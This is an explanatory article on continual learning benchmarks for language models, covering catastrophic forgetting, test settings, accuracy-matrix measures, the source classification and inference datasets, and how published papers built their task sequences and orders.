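# Continual learning benchmarks built from text classification, inference and reading-comprehension datasets: design and pitfalls

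## What a continual learning benchmark measures

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. For language models, a task is usually an existing dataset, such as one for sorting news items by topic, predicting the star rating of a review, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers train the model on each dataset in turn, then test it on all of them. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

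A neural network forgets old data because training on new data changes the same parameters that store what it learned before. Each small change lowers the error on the current examples, and when these all come from a new dataset, nothing penalises a change that raises the error on the old one. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks forgot most of what they had learned from a first set of data after only a little training on a second. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

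Large pretrained models also forget. In *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5-large on fifteen datasets one after another, with no measure against forgetting. Its average accuracy at the end was 7.4 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent when they trained it on all fifteen at once.

A continual learning benchmark has five parts: the tasks, their order, a training rule, a test rule and a score. The training rule sets how many examples the model gets, how many times it trains on them and whether it may revisit old ones. The test rule sets what information the model gets about an item besides its text. In the fifteen-dataset experiment, Wang and colleagues used three task orders, gave the model 1,000 training examples per task and no access to earlier data, withheld the task name at test time, and scored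 average accuracy after the last task. Each of these choices can change the result. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network with no protection against forgetting on twenty tasks of rotated handwritten digits. Its final average accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.43 when they increased the number of passes over each task from one to five.

### The models and the methods

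Two types of model appear in text benchmarks. The first is an encoder, usually BERT, with a classifier head. The encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and the head, a small output layer, turns those numbers into one score per class. *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (2022) tests BERT this way on five text classification datasets. The second type is a text generator such as T5 or LLaMA, which writes its answer in words, for example "positive", "entailment" or "sports". A generator can write a word that does not belong to the task, such as "entailment" in reply to a restaurant review. This is probably how an average can fall to 7.4 per cent on tasks that mostly have two to five labels, where guessing among the right labels would score far higher.

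Training every parameter of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many methods train a small set of added parameters instead. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, A and B. At rank 8, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix needs 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trainable vectors placed before the input text and processed like extra words.

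Surveys usually group methods for reducing forgetting into three families. Replay methods retrain the model on stored or generated examples of earlier tasks while it learns a new one. Regularization methods penalize changes likely to damage performance on earlier tasks. The best-known, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), scales the penalty on each parameter by an estimate of how much earlier tasks depend on it. Methods in the third family give each task separate or added parameters and freeze the old ones. Some methods belong to more than one family. Wang and colleagues' O-LoRA, for example, adds a new adapter for every task and also penalizes overlap between its directions and those of the earlier adapters.

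### What the model knows at test time

Benchmarks fall into three settings according to their test rule. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) lists the settings in order of difficulty, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the definitions in general use.

In the task-incremental setting, the tester tells the model which task each item belongs to. For example, the tester might give the model a pair of sentences from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another: "A man is playing guitar on a stage" and "A man is performing". The tester also identifies the pair as an MNLI item, so the model only has to choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction.

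In the domain-incremental setting, the labels stay the same while the kind of text changes. For example, a model learns to predict ratings of one to five stars for Amazon product reviews, and then for Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The model isn't told which site a review came from, and doesn't need this information because both sites use the same labels.

In the class-incremental setting, the model must choose among all classes seen so far. Suppose it has learned the four topics of AG News, a collection of news items, and then the fourteen categories of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries. It must now choose among eighteen labels for an AG News item about a software firm's quarterly profit. The correct label is "business", but DBpedia has a "company" category, and the model must infer which dataset's labels apply.

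Any sequence of tasks with equal numbers of classes can be run under all three rules, so researchers can measure the effect of the rule alone. Van de Ven and colleagues did this by splitting the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the domain-incremental version, the model only had to classify a digit as the first or second of its pair. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five tasks.

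| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence, no protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Training on all tasks at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

EWC appears to solve the problem in the first column but to do no better than using no method in the last. A model that classifies the two most recent digits perfectly and gets the other eight wrong would score 20 per cent, almost exactly EWC's score in that column. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that the penalty preserves the network's ability to tell 0 from 1 and lets it learn to tell 2 from 3, but gives it no chance to compare 1 with 2. Replay allows that comparison by training on old and new digits together. These were small networks trained from scratch on images, so the size of the gaps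 may not carry over to pretrained language models, but the warning about comparing results across settings still applies.

The high scores in the task-incremental column also need careful interpretation. If the model is given the task identity, using a separate small network for each task prevents forgetting by construction. In the same experiment, separate networks scored 99.6 per cent, ahead of both EWC and replay. A method's low forgetting therefore means little unless the method also improves on separate networks, by sharing something useful between tasks or by using fewer resources. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) describes the extreme case of a task with only one class, where naming the task gives away the answer.

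Work on text moved early towards withholding dataset identifiers from models. *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on a stream of examples without these identifiers, though the wording of a text or a list of permitted answers can still show which dataset an example came from.

### The accuracy matrix

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) describes four possible outcomes of training a model on one more task: it may learn the new task and lose the old ones, keep the old ones and fail at the new one, manage both, or manage neither. To tell these outcomes apart, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training and recording the results in a matrix. Here a(i,j) is the accuracy on task i after training on task j, following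 Wang and colleagues. Many papers, including Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, reverse the indices, so their matrices are the transpose of this one.

The percentages below are invented. The three columns on the right form the matrix, and the first column gives the pretrained model's accuracy before any of this training.

| Tested on | Before training | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
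| Task 1 | 25 | 80 | 84 | 62 |
| Task 2 | 50 | 56 | 90 | 78 |
| Task 3 | 33 | 29 | 41 | 70 |

Each row shows the score on one task over time. The score on task 1 is 80 when the model has just learned it, rises slightly from training on task 2, and then drops to 62.

Average accuracy is the mean of the last column, a(i,T) over all T tasks: (62 + 78 + 70) / 3 = 70.

Backward transfer measures the effect of later training on earlier tasks. It is the average of a(i,T) − a(i,i), the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after learning it, over every task but the last. If accuracy falls from 80 to 62 on the first of three tasks and from 90 to 78 on the second, backward transfer is ((62 − 80) + (78 − 90)) / 2 = −15. A negative value means that later training lowered average accuracy on the earlier tasks.

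Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting as the average drop from the model's best accuracy on each earlier task before the final stage to its final accuracy, which here is ((84 − 62) + (90 − 78)) / 2 = 17. This differs from backward transfer because accuracy on task 1 peaked at 84 after training on that task had ended. They defend their definition with a similar case, in which accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5. Backward transfer records a loss of 0.2, which leaves out the 0.1 that the model gained and then lost.

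Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on tasks the model has not yet been trained on. It is the average difference between accuracy on a task just before its turn, a(i,i−1), and baseline accuracy before training on any task. Here it is ((56 − 50) + (41 − 33)) / 2 = 7. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a randomly initialised network as the baseline. For a pretrained language model, the natural baseline is the pretrained model itself, as in the first column here, because otherwise gains from pretraining would count as forward transfer.

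Intransigence is failure to learn the new task. Measuring it requires the accuracy of a reference model trained jointly on all data up to and including that task, which is not in the matrix. If the reference models score 80, 92 and 78 on tasks 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the diagonal of the matrix from these scores gives an intransigence of 0, 2 and 8. The extra training runs take a lot of compute, and Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximate reference where a full one is not feasible.

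### Equal averages, different forgetting

Now suppose a second method, more protective of old tasks, produces this matrix from the same starting point:

| Tested on | Before training | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 25 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| Task 2 | 50 | 56 | 76 | 75 |
| Task 3 | 33 | 29 | 37 | 57 |

The average accuracy is again 70, but almost everything else has changed.

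| Measure | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70 | 70 |
| Backward transfer | −15 | −1.5 |
| Forgetting | 17 | 1.5 |
| Forward transfer | 7 | 5 |
| Intransigence on task 3 | 8 | 21 |

The first method learns new tasks well but forgets them, while the second forgets little but learns less well. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses "learning accuracy" for the mean of the diagonal. Average accuracy equals learning accuracy plus (T − 1)/T times backward transfer, which gives 80 − 10 = 70 for the first method and 71 − 1 = 70 for the second.

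Methods with similar average accuracy can differ in how well they learn tasks and how much they forget. In their rotated-digit experiment, with one pass over the data, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report an average accuracy of 0.55 for EWC and 0.56 for a set of small independent networks, one per task. Backward transfer was −0.19 for EWC and zero for the independent networks. With twenty tasks, these figures imply a learning accuracy of about 0.73 for EWC and 0.56 for the independent networks, so EWC learned the tasks much better but then lost that advantage through forgetting.

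If two models have equal average accuracy, the one that forgot less must have learned less in the first place. Which is better depends on the use. Someone who can retrain the model on old data later might well prefer the one that learned more at first. Larger backward transfer is therefore a doubtful reason to prefer one of two models with similar average accuracy, though Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend choosing the one with larger backward and forward transfer.

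Reporting only average performance hides the choice between a high average and low forgetting. Wang and colleagues, whose set-up many later papers follow, define no other score for their two main benchmarks. The best method can differ between the two measures. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on T5-large. LFPT5, which trains a soft prompt and generates its own examples for replay, had the highest average performance (50.69), while O-LoRA had the lowest forgetting (9.13).

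### One name, several formulas

Papers use the same names for these measures but define them differently, and the definition of forward transfer varies most. Chen and colleagues subtract the accuracy of a model trained only on the task in question, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the same baseline in *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning*. If such models score 91 on task 2 and 76 on task 3, forward transfer in the first invented matrix is −35 instead of 7. Under this definition, forward transfer is positive only if a model that has not yet trained on a task beats one that has, which will seldom happen. Sodhani and colleagues and *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malicious software, subtract no baseline and average all entries for tasks not yet learned. This gives (56 + 29 + 41) / 3 = 42, but even a model that only guessed would score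 well above zero.

The sign of backward transfer can mean different things in different papers. In the original definition, a higher value is better. *Little by Little* (2025) describes the measure as average degradation and states that a lower value means less forgetting. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) explicitly reverses the subtraction and calls the result negative backward transfer, so the first matrix would score +15.

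*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) measures forgetting as a task's best accuracy at any stage, including the final one, minus its final accuracy, so the result is never negative. If a task's accuracy rises from an earlier best of 70 to 75 at the end, this formula gives 0. Chaudhry and colleagues exclude the final stage when finding the best accuracy, so their formula gives −5, which can offset a loss on another task.

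"Average" accuracy is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues list the mean of the final accuracies, the mean over the whole matrix, and "average incremental accuracy", which averages accuracy over the tasks seen so far at each stage and then averages the stages. For the first matrix, these are 70, 65.6 and 79 respectively.

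## The source datasets and what their scores mean

An average accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well random guessing and a good model do on each dataset. On DBpedia, random guessing gets 7 per cent of items right and a good model gets 99 per cent. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, random guessing gets 50 per cent and a good model gets about 70 per cent. A fifteen-dataset average gives the two datasets equal weight.

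| Dataset | Input and question | Labels | Training / test items | Commonest label, % | High model score, % (human estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Business review: how many stars? | 5 | 650,000 / 50,000 | 20 | 67.6 |
| Amazon | Product review: how many stars? | 5 | 3,000,000 / 650,000 | 20 | 65.8 |
| IMDB | Film review: positive or negative? | 2 | 25,000 / 25,000 | 50 | 96.1 |
| SST-2 | Sentence from a film review: positive or negative? | 2 | 67,000 / 872 | 51 | 95.8 |
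| AG News | News title and description: which topic? | 4 | 120,000 / 7,600 | 25 | 95.6 |
| DBpedia | Wikipedia title and abstract: what kind of thing? | 14 | 560,000 / 70,000 | 7 | 99.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | Question and best answer: which topic? | 10 | 1,400,000 / 60,000 | 10 | 77.6 |
| MNLI | Two sentences: does the first entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 393,000 / 9,815 | 35 | 92 |
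| RTE | Two texts: does the first entail the second? | 2 | 2,500 / 277 | 50 | 88.2 (93.6) |
| CB | Short text and a claim: entailed, contradicted or neither? | 3 | 250 / 56 | 48 | 95.2 (98.9) |
| BoolQ | Passage and a question: yes or no? | 2 | 9,427 / 3,270 | 62 | 87.1 (89.0) |
| MultiRC | Paragraph, question and candidate answers: is each true? | 2 | 5,100 / 953 | 56 | F1 84.4, exact match 52.5 (81.8, 51.9) |
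| QQP | Two questions: do they mean the same? | 2 | 364,000 / 40,430 | 63 | 91.1, mean of accuracy and F1 |
| WiC | Two sentences sharing a word: same meaning? | 2 | 6,000 / 638 | 50 | 69.9 (80.0) |
| COPA | Premise: which of two sentences is its cause or effect? | 2 | 400 / 100 | 50 | 90.6 (100) |
| SQuAD | Passage and question: find the answer | Span of text | 90,000 / 10,000 | None | F1 only |
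| TriviaQA, Web and Wikipedia | Trivia question and evidence: find the answer | Span of text | 76,000 / 10,000 and 60,000 / 8,000 | None | F1 only |
| QuAC | Dialogue about an article: find the answer | Span of text | 80,000 / 7,000 | None | F1 only |

MNLI, RTE, QQP and SST-2 come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and CB, BoolQ, MultiRC, WiC and COPA come from its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The test labels for both are private, so continual learning papers usually test on the validation sets, as Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues explain in *Progressive Prompts* (2023). The table gives validation set sizes for these nine tasks.

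The model scores are high published results, but not always the highest. The Yelp figure dates from 2016, and later models have probably passed it. The scores for RTE and the SuperGLUE tasks are those of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, as listed in *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020). *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) reports a better system, with an overall SuperGLUE score of 90.6, just above the human estimate of 89.8. The MNLI figure is for the largest version of T5.

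### Sentiment

*Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) introduced the Yelp, Amazon, AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers datasets. The Yelp and Amazon sets have equal numbers of reviews for each star rating, so a model that always answers "three stars" gets 20% accuracy.

Progress on predicting star ratings has been slow. A convolutional network in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) scored 67.6 on Yelp and 63.8 on Amazon. Five years later, *LFPT5* (Qin and Joty, 2021) gave the Amazon record as 65.83. XLNet, a pretrained model, reached 70.4 in *Yelp Review Rating Prediction* (2020), but on a different sample of Yelp reviews.

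Predicting the exact number of stars is mostly what makes the task hard. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) tested five large language models only on whether an Amazon review was positive or negative, and all five scored between 97.4 and 98.0 without any training on the dataset. So models can tell whether a customer is pleased, but two equally pleased customers may give four stars and five. The text often doesn't show which rating the customer gave, and methods for preventing forgetting can't supply that missing information. Accuracy also treats a four-star guess for a five-star review as just as wrong as a one-star guess.

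IMDB and SST-2 texts are labelled only as positive or negative, and model accuracy on both datasets is close to its ceiling. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) reports 95.4 per cent accuracy on IMDB. The best of eleven recent language models in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) scored 96.1 per cent.

### Topic

AG News contains articles from the four largest categories of a corpus of about 497,000 news articles: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Counting words is enough to classify most of the articles correctly. In 2015, a linear classifier using short word sequences reached 92.4% accuracy.

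| Model | Training on AG News | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models, 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters | None | 83.2 to 89.0 |
| Naive Bayes, a word-counting method | 10,000 items | 89.1 |
| Best of eleven language models | None | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 8,192 items | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 items | 93.3 |

The Naive Bayes, Qwen3-8B and five-model figures come from Sada and colleagues. The eleven-model figure comes from *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, and the RoBERTa-large figure from *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026). A few thousand labelled examples help more here than a 37-fold increase in model size. The ranking of the five large models is uncertain because each classified only 500 items, but trained models consistently score higher.

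This is probably because AG News has its own conventions for borderline stories, such as whether a chipmaker's profits count as business or technology, and a model can learn these only from the dataset's labels. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), RoBERTa trained on the full training set scored 94.65 on a validation split, still below the record of 95.55 that Qin and Joty listed in 2021.

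DBpedia is easier because Zhang and colleagues chose fourteen classes that don't overlap, such as company, athlete and natural place. Their linear classifier scored 98.7 in 2015, the same as GPT-5.1 without fine-tuning in 2026, and fine-tuned BERT scores 99.3. DBpedia is therefore almost useless for comparing how well methods learn, but it makes forgetting easy to see, since a model's score can fall from 99 to zero.

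Yahoo Answers has ten broad categories, including "Education & Reference", "Business & Finance" and "Society & Culture". Users picked the category when they posted, and a question about paying for university could reasonably go in several. Scores rose from 71.0 for the best linear model in 2015 to 75.2 for a convolutional network in 2016 and 77.6 by 2021. As with star ratings, the slow progress suggests, but doesn't prove, that many of the remaining errors come from ambiguous labels.

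### Natural-language inference

In MNLI, crowd workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote a second one, the hypothesis, to match a given label. Their wording often gave clues to the label. For example, workers asked for a contradiction often used words like "no" and "never". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier given only the hypotheses. It labelled about 53 per cent of MNLI examples correctly, compared with about 35 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

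Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, repeated the procedure on a diagnostic set they had written by hand to avoid such clues. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 32.7 and 36.4, close to chance. A continual learning model that scores 53 on MNLI after later training may therefore still use the clues but have lost the ability to compare two sentences.

RTE combines data from four annual competitions and has two labels, because its compilers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment". A model that learns MNLI and then RTE has to answer the same kind of question with a different set of labels.

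CB tests whether a model can tell if a writer is committed to the truth of a clause inside a sentence. It has few neutral examples, so a model can fail on that class and still have high accuracy. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's predictions for a class that are right) and recall (the share of that class it finds). Always giving the most common label yields 48.4% accuracy. F1 is 2 × 0.484 / 1.484 = 0.65 for that label and zero for the other two, so the average over classes is 21.7%. Razdaibiedina and colleagues score CB by accuracy alone.

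### Reading comprehension and the remaining tasks

BoolQ pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia passages. About 62 per cent of the answers are "yes". In the SuperGLUE experiments, a model that averaged word vectors scored 62.1, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time. A final BoolQ score of 62 can therefore mean that a model has forgotten the task entirely, which can only be detected by measuring accuracy separately on questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no".

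MultiRC gives several candidate answers to each question, and any number of them can be true. SuperGLUE reports both F1 over all the answers and exact match, which is the share of questions for which the model judges every candidate correctly. Exact match is much stricter. If a question has five candidates and a model judges each one correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 44 per cent of the time.

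A failed model's F1 on MultiRC also depends heavily on which label it gives to every answer. Calling every answer true scores 61.1, which implies that about 44 per cent of the answers are true. The word-vector model scored 0.0, the same score a model would get by calling every answer false. Razdaibiedina and colleagues average F1 and exact match, so even a model that matched the human estimate would score only about 67 on MultiRC in their fifteen-task mean. *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* also notes many typos in MultiRC.

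De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a separate question-answering sequence from SQuAD, TriviaQA and QuAC. For all three, the model marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage, so the output format stays the same. F1 measures the word overlap between the marked text and the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen" and the model marks "Roald Amundsen", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Because F1 gives credit for partial answers, it shouldn't be averaged with classification accuracy.

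In QQP, 63 per cent of question pairs differ in meaning, and the official test set has a different label distribution from the training set. WiC has the lowest estimated human score of the two-label tasks, at 80. People score 100 on COPA, but it has only 400 training examples.

### Floors and ceilings in the average

Qin and Joty list full-data records of 99.38 for DBpedia, 95.55 for AG News, 77.62 for Yahoo and 65.83 for Amazon, with a mean of 84.6. A method that matched all four records and forgot nothing would therefore score about 85. Adding Yelp lowers this to about 81. The same calculation for the fifteen tasks, using the scores in the first table, gives about 85.

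Less training data lowers the reference score from separate training. With 16 examples per class, Qin and Joty's separately trained soft prompts for T5-large averaged 73.0 on the four datasets. The score on Amazon fell the most, to 43.7, while the score on DBpedia stayed at 97.4. A continual learner averaging 70 would be close to this 16-example reference but far below the full-data one.

A model that always predicts each dataset's most common label scores 16 on the five-dataset benchmark and about 40 on the fifteen-dataset one. This second baseline is nearer 34 under Razdaibiedina and colleagues' mixed scoring of QQP and MultiRC. Their sequentially fine-tuned BERT scored 41.7 with 1,000 examples per class, so a model could reach most of that score by retaining only each dataset's most common label.

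Forgetting a dataset can lower the mean score more when the range between the dataset's floor and ceiling is wide. A fall from 99 to 7 on DBpedia lowers a fifteen-task mean by 6.1 points, while a fall from 70 to 50 on WiC lowers it by 1.3. Rescaling each score between its floor and ceiling would give every dataset the same range. On that scale, a score of 70 becomes 64 per cent on AG News but only 31 per cent on BoolQ. However, rescaling magnifies random error on datasets with a narrow range.

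Pooling test items also changes how much each dataset counts toward the score. Qin and Joty report accuracy on the combined test set, and their percentages are consistent with a set of 3,300 items: 1,400 from DBpedia, 700 each from AG News and Yahoo, and 500 from Amazon. In one task order, LFPT5 finished with 98.00 on DBpedia, 59.86 on AG News, 10.57 on Yahoo and 9.20 on Amazon. The combined accuracy is 57.9, but the unweighted mean of the four scores is 44.4. Comparing the 57.9 with another paper's task average would overrate LFPT5 by more than 13 points.

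### Small test sets

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a different score. For accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The accuracies in this table are assumed values that illustrate the size of the standard error.

| Dataset | Test items | One item, in points of the task score | One item, in points of a fifteen-task mean | Standard error, in points (assumed accuracy) |
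|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 1.79 | 0.12 | 5.3 (80%) |
| COPA | 100 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 4.9 (60%) |
| RTE | 277 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 2.6 (75%) |
| WiC | 638 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.9 (65%) |
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.9 (93%) |
| AG News | 7,600 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.4 (85%) |

On CB, a 95 per cent interval around a score of 80 runs from roughly 70 to 90. Under similar assumptions for the other nine datasets, the standard error of the fifteen-task mean is about 0.55 points. CB and COPA, which have 156 items in total, account for about three quarters of the variance of that mean. Dropping both would cut the standard error to about 0.3 points.

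The standard error of the difference between two methods' scores is about 0.8 points if their errors are independent. It is smaller if the methods tend to fail on the same items, which is likely, but calculating it then requires item-by-item results. On T5-large with 1,000 examples per class, Progressive Prompts scored 79.5, per-task fine-tuning 78.1 and LFPT5 69.2. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the 10.3-point lead over LFPT5, but it might explain the 1.4-point lead over per-task fine-tuning.

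Averaging over three task orders reduces the variation that comes from training, but not the uncertainty that comes from evaluating on so few CB items, because every run uses the same 56.

The private SuperGLUE test sets are larger, with 250 items for CB and 500 for COPA, and using them would roughly halve the error on both. But SuperGLUE allows each user only six submissions a month. Filling in the accuracy matrix for a single fifteen-task run requires fifteen rounds of testing, which would take about two and a half months.

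## How datasets are assembled into task sequences

Building a benchmark from these datasets means choosing which ones to include, how many examples to draw from each, which labels to treat as the same, and what order to train in. Most of the choices researchers still follow come from five papers published between 2019 and 2023. The later papers borrowed from the earlier ones, often inexactly.

### The five-dataset stream

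The five-dataset benchmark comes from de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, who took all five datasets from Zhang and colleagues. The largest, Amazon, has 25 times as many training examples as the smallest, AG News, so the team drew 115,000 training examples (just under the size of AG News) and 7,600 test examples from each dataset. They trained their BERT model on the resulting 575,000 examples in a single pass, without indicating which dataset an example came from or when one dataset ended and the next began.

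Drawing the same number of examples from each dataset gives unequal numbers per class when the datasets have different numbers of classes. In one such sample, AG News has about 29,000 training examples for each of its four topics, and DBpedia has about 8,000 for each of its fourteen categories.

The five datasets have 38 labels between them, but Yelp and Amazon both use one to five stars. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues merged these two sets of labels, which left 33 classes. Otherwise, a model that correctly predicted four stars for an Amazon review could have been marked wrong for choosing Yelp's four-star label. With merged labels, Yelp and Amazon are the same task on different text, so the sequence is class-incremental except between these two datasets, where it is domain-incremental.

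Merging also protects the two review datasets, Amazon and Yelp, from forgetting. In two of the four orders that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested, Amazon came fourth. A model with no protection against forgetting ended with 4.3 per cent accuracy on Amazon when Yahoo Answers came last, and 57.9 per cent when Yelp came last. The five scores for the second of these orders average 22.0, but the paper's summary gives 27.8, so at least one number is wrong, though an error large enough to remove the contrast seems unlikely. A sequence that contains both review datasets therefore tests forgetting less severely than five unrelated tasks would.

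The same paper's second stream, for question answering, consists of SQuAD, QuAC and the two sections of TriviaQA, which are left at unequal sizes. Each of the four orders begins with a different part. The answer format never changes, so the model has no new labels to learn. Forgetting was much milder than in classification. A model with no protection against forgetting averaged 53.1 F1 on question answering, compared with 67.8 for multitask training. In classification, it averaged 18.4 per cent, compared with 73.6 for multitask training.

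### Smaller training sets

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Text Classification with Information Disentanglement Based Regularization*, kept the five datasets, the merged labels and the 7,600 test examples. But for most of their experiments they drew only 2,000 training examples per class, because of limited computing resources. This cut the stream from 575,000 examples to 76,000. It also changed the balance between datasets, since DBpedia now had 28,000 examples and AG News 8,000. They drew an equally large validation set, so training and validation together used 152,000 labelled examples.

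They also introduced a three-task sequence of AG News, Yelp and Yahoo Answers, and ran it in three orders, each starting with a different dataset. To compare their method, IDBR, with earlier ones, they ran the original four orders at full size, minus 500 examples per class held out for validation. IDBR needs task labels during training because one of its components learns to predict which task a text belongs to. Like the model of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, it receives no task labels at test time.

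Qin and Joty moved the benchmark from BERT to T5 and cut the large training sets to 16 examples per class, with another 16 per class for validation. They also left out Yelp. The remaining four datasets (AG News, Amazon, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers) have 33 classes in total, the same number as the five datasets with merged labels, but no two of them share labels. The full training set across all four tasks has 528 examples.

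Each of the three task orders was run once, apparently with a new random sample of examples each time, so a difference between two runs could come from the order or from the examples.

An appendix to the same paper contains an early mix of GLUE tasks with topic and review datasets. Qin and Joty added five inference datasets (MNLI, RTE, CB, SciTail and SICK) to the original four. Their method, LFPT5, scored 44.0 per cent on these nine tasks, compared with 52.7 per cent on the original four.

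### Fifteen tasks

Razdaibiedina and colleagues argued that sequences of three to five tasks were too short to be realistic, and built a sequence of fifteen. They added IMDB, four GLUE tasks and five SuperGLUE tasks to the original five datasets. The full sequence has 60 classes if each dataset's labels are counted separately.

They made three versions, with 20, 200 and 1,000 training examples per class, and trained each soft prompt for 10 to 300 passes, depending on the amount of data. They gave the model the task identity during both training and testing. They used the published GLUE and SuperGLUE validation sets as test sets, so they took new validation sets from the training data.

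This last step can't have worked as described for every task. The paper's main text puts the new validation sets at 500 examples per class, while its appendix puts them at 500 in total. CB has only 250 training examples and COPA 400, so neither has enough for even 500 validation examples. RTE has about 2,500, but 1,000 per class for training and 500 per class for validation would require 3,000. For these tasks, either the training sets must be smaller than the "1,000 per class" label implies, or the validation sets must be smaller than stated.

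Wang and colleagues kept the fifteen tasks and their orders but put a written instruction and a list of permitted answers before each text. For AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers, the instruction is to give the topic of the paragraph. The four sentiment datasets share a second instruction and the three inference datasets share a third, while QQP, BoolQ, MultiRC and WiC each have their own. The published list has no instruction for COPA.

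Wang and colleagues made three other changes. They trained the model for a single pass over the data. They scored QQP and MultiRC by accuracy alone, whereas Razdaibiedina and colleagues averaged two measures, so the two fifteen-task means are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues also report using 1,000 random examples per task, citing Razdaibiedina and colleagues, who used 1,000 per class. For DBpedia, which has 14 classes, that means 1,000 examples instead of 14,000.

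The table compares the recipes. The class counts treat labels from different datasets as distinct, except where a paper merged the star ratings.

| Recipe | Tasks | Classes | Training examples | Of which DBpedia | Passes | Task identity at test time | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, classification | 5 | 33 | 115,000 per task | 115,000 | 1 | No | 4 |
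| de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, question answering | 4 | None | 60,000 to 90,000 per task | None | 1 | No | 4 |
| Huang and colleagues, reduced | 3 or 5 | 19 or 33 | 2,000 per class | 0 or 28,000 | Not stated | No | 6 |
| Huang and colleagues, full | 5 | 33 | 115,000 per task, less 500 per class | 108,000 | Not stated | No | 4 |
| Qin and Joty | 4 | 33 | 16 per class | 224 | Not stated | No | 3 |
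| Razdaibiedina and colleagues | 15 | 60 | 20, 200 or 1,000 per class | 280, 2,800 or 14,000 | 10 to 300 | Yes | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, short | 4 | 33 | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | No | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, long | 15 | 60 | 1,000 per task | 1,000 | 1 | No | 3 |

### Task orders and their numbers

Papers usually refer to task orders by number, but the numbers change from paper to paper.

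| Training order | de Masson d'Autume and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Qin and Joty | Razdaibiedina and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, Yelp, Amazon, Yahoo, DBpedia | iv | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| Yelp, Yahoo, Amazon, DBpedia, AG News | iii | 5 | – | 5 | – |
| DBpedia, Yahoo, AG News, Amazon, Yelp | ii | 6 | – | 6 | – |
| Yelp, AG News, DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo | i | 7 | – | 7 | – |
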